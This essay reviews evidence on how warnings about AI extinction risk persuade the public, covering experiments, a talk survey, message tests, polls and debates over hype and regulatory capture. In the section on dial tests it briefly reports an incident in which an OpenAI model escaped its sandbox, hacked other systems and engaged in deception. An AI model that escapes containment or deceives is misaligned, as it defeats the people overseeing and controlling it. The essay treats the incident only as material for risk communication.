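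Whether a forecast can fail depends mostly on whether it names a date. "AI could end humanity" can't fail, because it is compatible with any future in which people are still alive. *AI 2027* put a year on its scenario, and critics declared the scenario postponed before that year had begun. A campaigner who wants to exaggerate without risking a failed forecast would therefore leave out the date, and Sah and colleagues' experiment suggests that she would persuade people who can't check her claims if she also sounded sure.

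A speaker who avoids checkable claims gives up some credibility, however. People rated a confident and accurate adviser at about 3.5 out of 5 when they couldn't check whether he was right, and at 4.4 when they had seen that he was. A speaker can earn the higher rating only by making claims that could turn out wrong. In AI, those claims are forecasts about the next year or two, such as how long a task AI systems will be able to complete or how much of a company's code they will write. These are also the forecasts in which people can detect exaggeration.

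Leaving the date out of a forecast does not hide the motive behind it, which can come to light at any time, including the weeks when a government is deciding what to do. People who work on AI risk also publish their estimates more than most experts do, on blogs, in surveys and on podcasts, so a critic may need only a search engine to compare a headline with its author's own estimate. The listener in the earlier example, who assumes that unreliable sources often make strong claims, already lost most of her trust on hearing one. Learning that this source had doubled the figure on purpose would confirm her suspicion.

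## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Researchers have studied exaggeration with tornado warnings, vaccines and jars of coins, but have tested AI warnings only a handful of times. Those tests mostly measured whether people became more worried or which message they preferred. No published experiment appears to have given some people a strong AI warning and others a milder one from the same speaker, then measured how much each group trusted that speaker.

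### Headlines about extinction

The largest tests are three experiments that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American, and reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about threats from AI to human survival. Other groups read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the quality of the writing similar across groups.

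In the first experiment, the extinction headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the scale's range. When Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new people, the effect was 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

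The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about harms that are already happening. They found no consistent sign of this, and people rated present harms as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious present harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, but this was just short of statistical significance and did not recur in the third. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether extinction stories divert research funders and regulators, who have limited budgets and time, from present harms.

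In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, frightening headlines moved beliefs a little without reducing other concerns. Because the comparison group read nothing, the experiments can't show whether calmer headlines about the same danger would have had the same effect. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't ask people how much they trusted the newspaper or the experts in the stories.

Some much rougher polls suggest that a plain figure can lower concern. In 2024, two people who had been collecting arguments about AI risk polled about 570 Americans over four rounds, though they did not analyze the results carefully. Each respondent estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round,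 where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate and seven raised it.

The argument from expert opinion did worst. It told people that experts put the risk at about 5%, while the respondents' own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. A reader of the results suggested this gap as the reason. If so, some respondents took the experts' figure at face value and became less worried. Announcing a bigger number might avoid that, but only by keeping these people more worried than the experts are.

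### Before and after a talk

The survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* comes closer to testing a very strong claim. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then took questions from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for 35 minutes and from the audience for another 13. Soares and Kestin wrote the paper together, so Soares helped assess the effect of his own talk.

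The audience answered the same questions before and after. People estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, and those who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most.

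| How much the person had already heard about the argument | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone, including one person who had heard nothing | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

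The audience seems to have discounted Soares's claim. If the claim corresponds to the top range, above 95%, the audience started about 47 points below it and moved about 6 points toward it, or 14% of the way. People who had heard only a little moved about a quarter of the way, close to the average weight Yaniv's students gave to advice about historical dates.

But the results could have been the same even if the audience suspected no exaggeration. People who already have an opinion usually end up somewhere between their own view and the speaker's, even when they think the speaker is perfectly sincere. The audience was also responding to more than one claim, because Kestin raised counterarguments. For example, he asked whether human values might be easier for language models to learn because the models train on human text. Soares and Kestin suggest that experts may have been better able to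 follow such points, though only two experts changed their answers.

The answer ranges also hid some changes. Most of the middle ones were 20 points wide, so someone who moved from 42% to 58% counted as unmoved. Among the 15 people who had heard a little, nine moved up by about 20 points each on average and six showed no change, so "a quarter of the way" describes the group better than its individual members. To find out whether listeners were discounting the claim, Soares would have needed to give a milder one to a similar audience. A speaker who said 20% might have lowered the estimates of listeners who began at around 50%.

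Other explanations are harder to rule out because there was no control group. People who have just heard an hour of argument that AI could kill everyone may feel they ought to report a higher number, even anonymously. The attendees had also chosen to come to an event with an alarming title. Only 89 of about 180 answered both surveys, so anyone who left early because the talk irritated them would not appear in the results.

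In the survey, confidence in the estimates rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. It rose by 0.8 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject, so those newest to it became both more worried and more sure. The survey did not measure trust in Soares. Some people who moved towards his view may have come to think him less reliable, as the listener did in the earlier worked example, and the survey would have recorded only their change of view.

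### Compelling messages and public action

To find out which warnings would get people to act, Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by children, weapons of mass destruction, then inequality and mental health, with existential risk last. They write in their abstract that existential risk was the weakest theme across all demographics, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

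A forced choice ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them is persuasive. Someone who found all 18 convincing would still have had to call some the least compelling. People's judgments of what is compelling may also be a poor guide to what changes their minds. In the informal polls, one of the eleven arguments was a decoy about how AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates of the danger.

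Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can drag down the whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. A high score for jobs may not lead to action, since people in the team's focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own jobs as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

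The test varied the subject of the warning and did not isolate the effect of stronger wording, so it isn't direct evidence on whether to overstate the risk. A researcher who fears extinction would apply the results by talking about jobs or children first. Soares would probably object that this hides what the researcher is worried about, much as talking about terrorists does.

A forum essay, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, looks for the same pattern in people's behaviour. PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. In the same period, a petition with more than 1,800 signatures stopped a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. The comparison is suggestive but uneven, because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a protest. The townspeople also had a specific project to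 oppose and a realistic chance of stopping it, and health research suggests that such efficacy matters a good deal.

Polls also show that people can believe AI is dangerous without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list. Headlines giving a higher probability of extinction would probably do little to reach these people, since they already hold a more alarming view than most researchers do.

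### A real incident

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested warnings about AI on groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In these dial tests, participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a script. Engagious reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026).

In the first round, in late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, in August, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced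 the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Risks that people had dismissed as fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

The incident gave the script a claim that people could check, which a higher probability would not have done. Listeners have no direct experience of superintelligence, so they have to judge a warning about it mainly by who is speaking, but they can judge a report of an incident by whether it happened. A campaigner who used such an incident would have no need to exaggerate, and doing so would forfeit its main advantage, because reporters could check her version.

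These results are weaker evidence than an experiment would give. Engagious does not name a client, give the number of participants or publish the dial scores. People in a focus group also hear one another's reactions, which can affect their own. Engagious made several changes between the rounds as well. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. The incident may well have made the difference, as Engagious believes, but the tests can't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

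In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious described, including government testing and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. If that holds more widely, the strength of the framing may matter less, because a campaigner who wants those rules might gain more from describing them clearly than from frightening people further.

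### The experiment that is missing

The marijuana research lacked a test of exaggeration, but one would be fairly cheap to run on warnings about AI. Researchers could take an expert whose published estimate of the risk is 10% and give three groups the same article with a headline figure of 10%, 20% or 90%. Readers would give their own estimate, guess what the expert really believes, and rate how much they trust the expert. Half of each group would then learn the expert's published estimate, and everyone would read a second warning from the same expert on another subject.

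The first answers would show whether a stronger headline brings beliefs closer to 10%, and the later ones would show how much credibility the source loses when people discover the overstatement. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people in each group, so six groups would need about 2,400. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that for each of their experiments. The 10% headline would also be a better comparison than no headline, because the case for overstatement depends on it working better than the honest message, not just better than saying nothing.

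### Hype and regulatory capture

Critics often respond to a warning about AI by asking what the speaker gains from it. One answer is hype, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end humanity is also advertising that power to investors and customers. Serazio (2026) makes this argument about extinction warnings in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Gary Marcus made it about forecasts of rapid AI progress.

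Another answer is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. On this view, the largest AI companies talk about catastrophe to bring in licences and safety tests that they can easily afford and smaller rivals can't. Soares says politicians came to see California's SB 1047 this way. Hoes and Gilardi cite a related charge from academics who study present harms, that talk of extinction suits technology companies because it draws attention away from the damage their products already do.

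People were quick to offer such explanations for Evan Hubinger's post in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many took his estimate of more than 10% for either a terrible gaffe or calculated "fear marketing", because it came weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. But his admission that the company had no plan for controlling superintelligence seems unlikely to attract investors.

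People can dismiss even an honest estimate as hype. A company can profit from a warning that is correct, so its motive doesn't settle whether the warning is true. But a listener learns little from the warning if she thinks the company would have issued it whether or not it was true. A warning from someone who has just resigned, like Jacob Coxon, is harder to dismiss as salesmanship.

Campaigners face a similar suspicion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were signing up content creators to spread warnings online. The creators may well believe what they say, but viewers who learn that a video came from an organised campaign have a reason to discount it.

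Axios also said that people inside and outside the laboratories hear a probability differently. Researchers can use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about a technology with no precedent, while people outside compare it with a one-in-ten chance that an aircraft will crash, which almost nobody would accept. If Axios is right, Hubinger's figure frightened people without being inflated, and listeners did not discount it. That is the opposite of what people who favor overstating assume, though it is a journalist's reading of an online uproar.

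### Whom Americans believed in autumn 2026

Days after Coxon's post, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

| | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
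|---|---|---|---|
| See at least a moderate risk | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Want to pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Want to continue for the benefits | 31% | 28% | 40% |

About half of Americans surveyed thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concludes that the sceptics are a loud minority. That is a fair description of views on the leaders' sincerity, but a quarter of the country is still a large group to have already dismissed the warnings as marketing.

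Sincerity is only part of credibility. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. Yet 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans think these leaders mean their warnings but don't trust them.

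That combination makes sense because a chief executive who says his product may kill everyone seems sincere, as he appears to be arguing against his own interests, but anyone who believes him has good reason to distrust him for continuing to build it. A researcher outside the companies would not have that problem, but neither poll covered trust in independent scientists or campaigners, who issue many of the strongest warnings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, Americans wanted scientific organisations and government regulators to decide how advanced AI develops, and technology companies came fourth.

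The distrust predates the September warnings. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' survey of five countries found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, compared with 33% who thought they did. Americans' general opinion of AI also changed little after the debate about extinction broke out. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the debate.

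Over a longer period, worry has grown among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. On average, three years of warnings had neither persuaded conservatives nor put them off. Strong warnings may not explain the rise among liberals, because AI also became far more capable over the same period, and by the end of it a Republican president was dismissing the danger.
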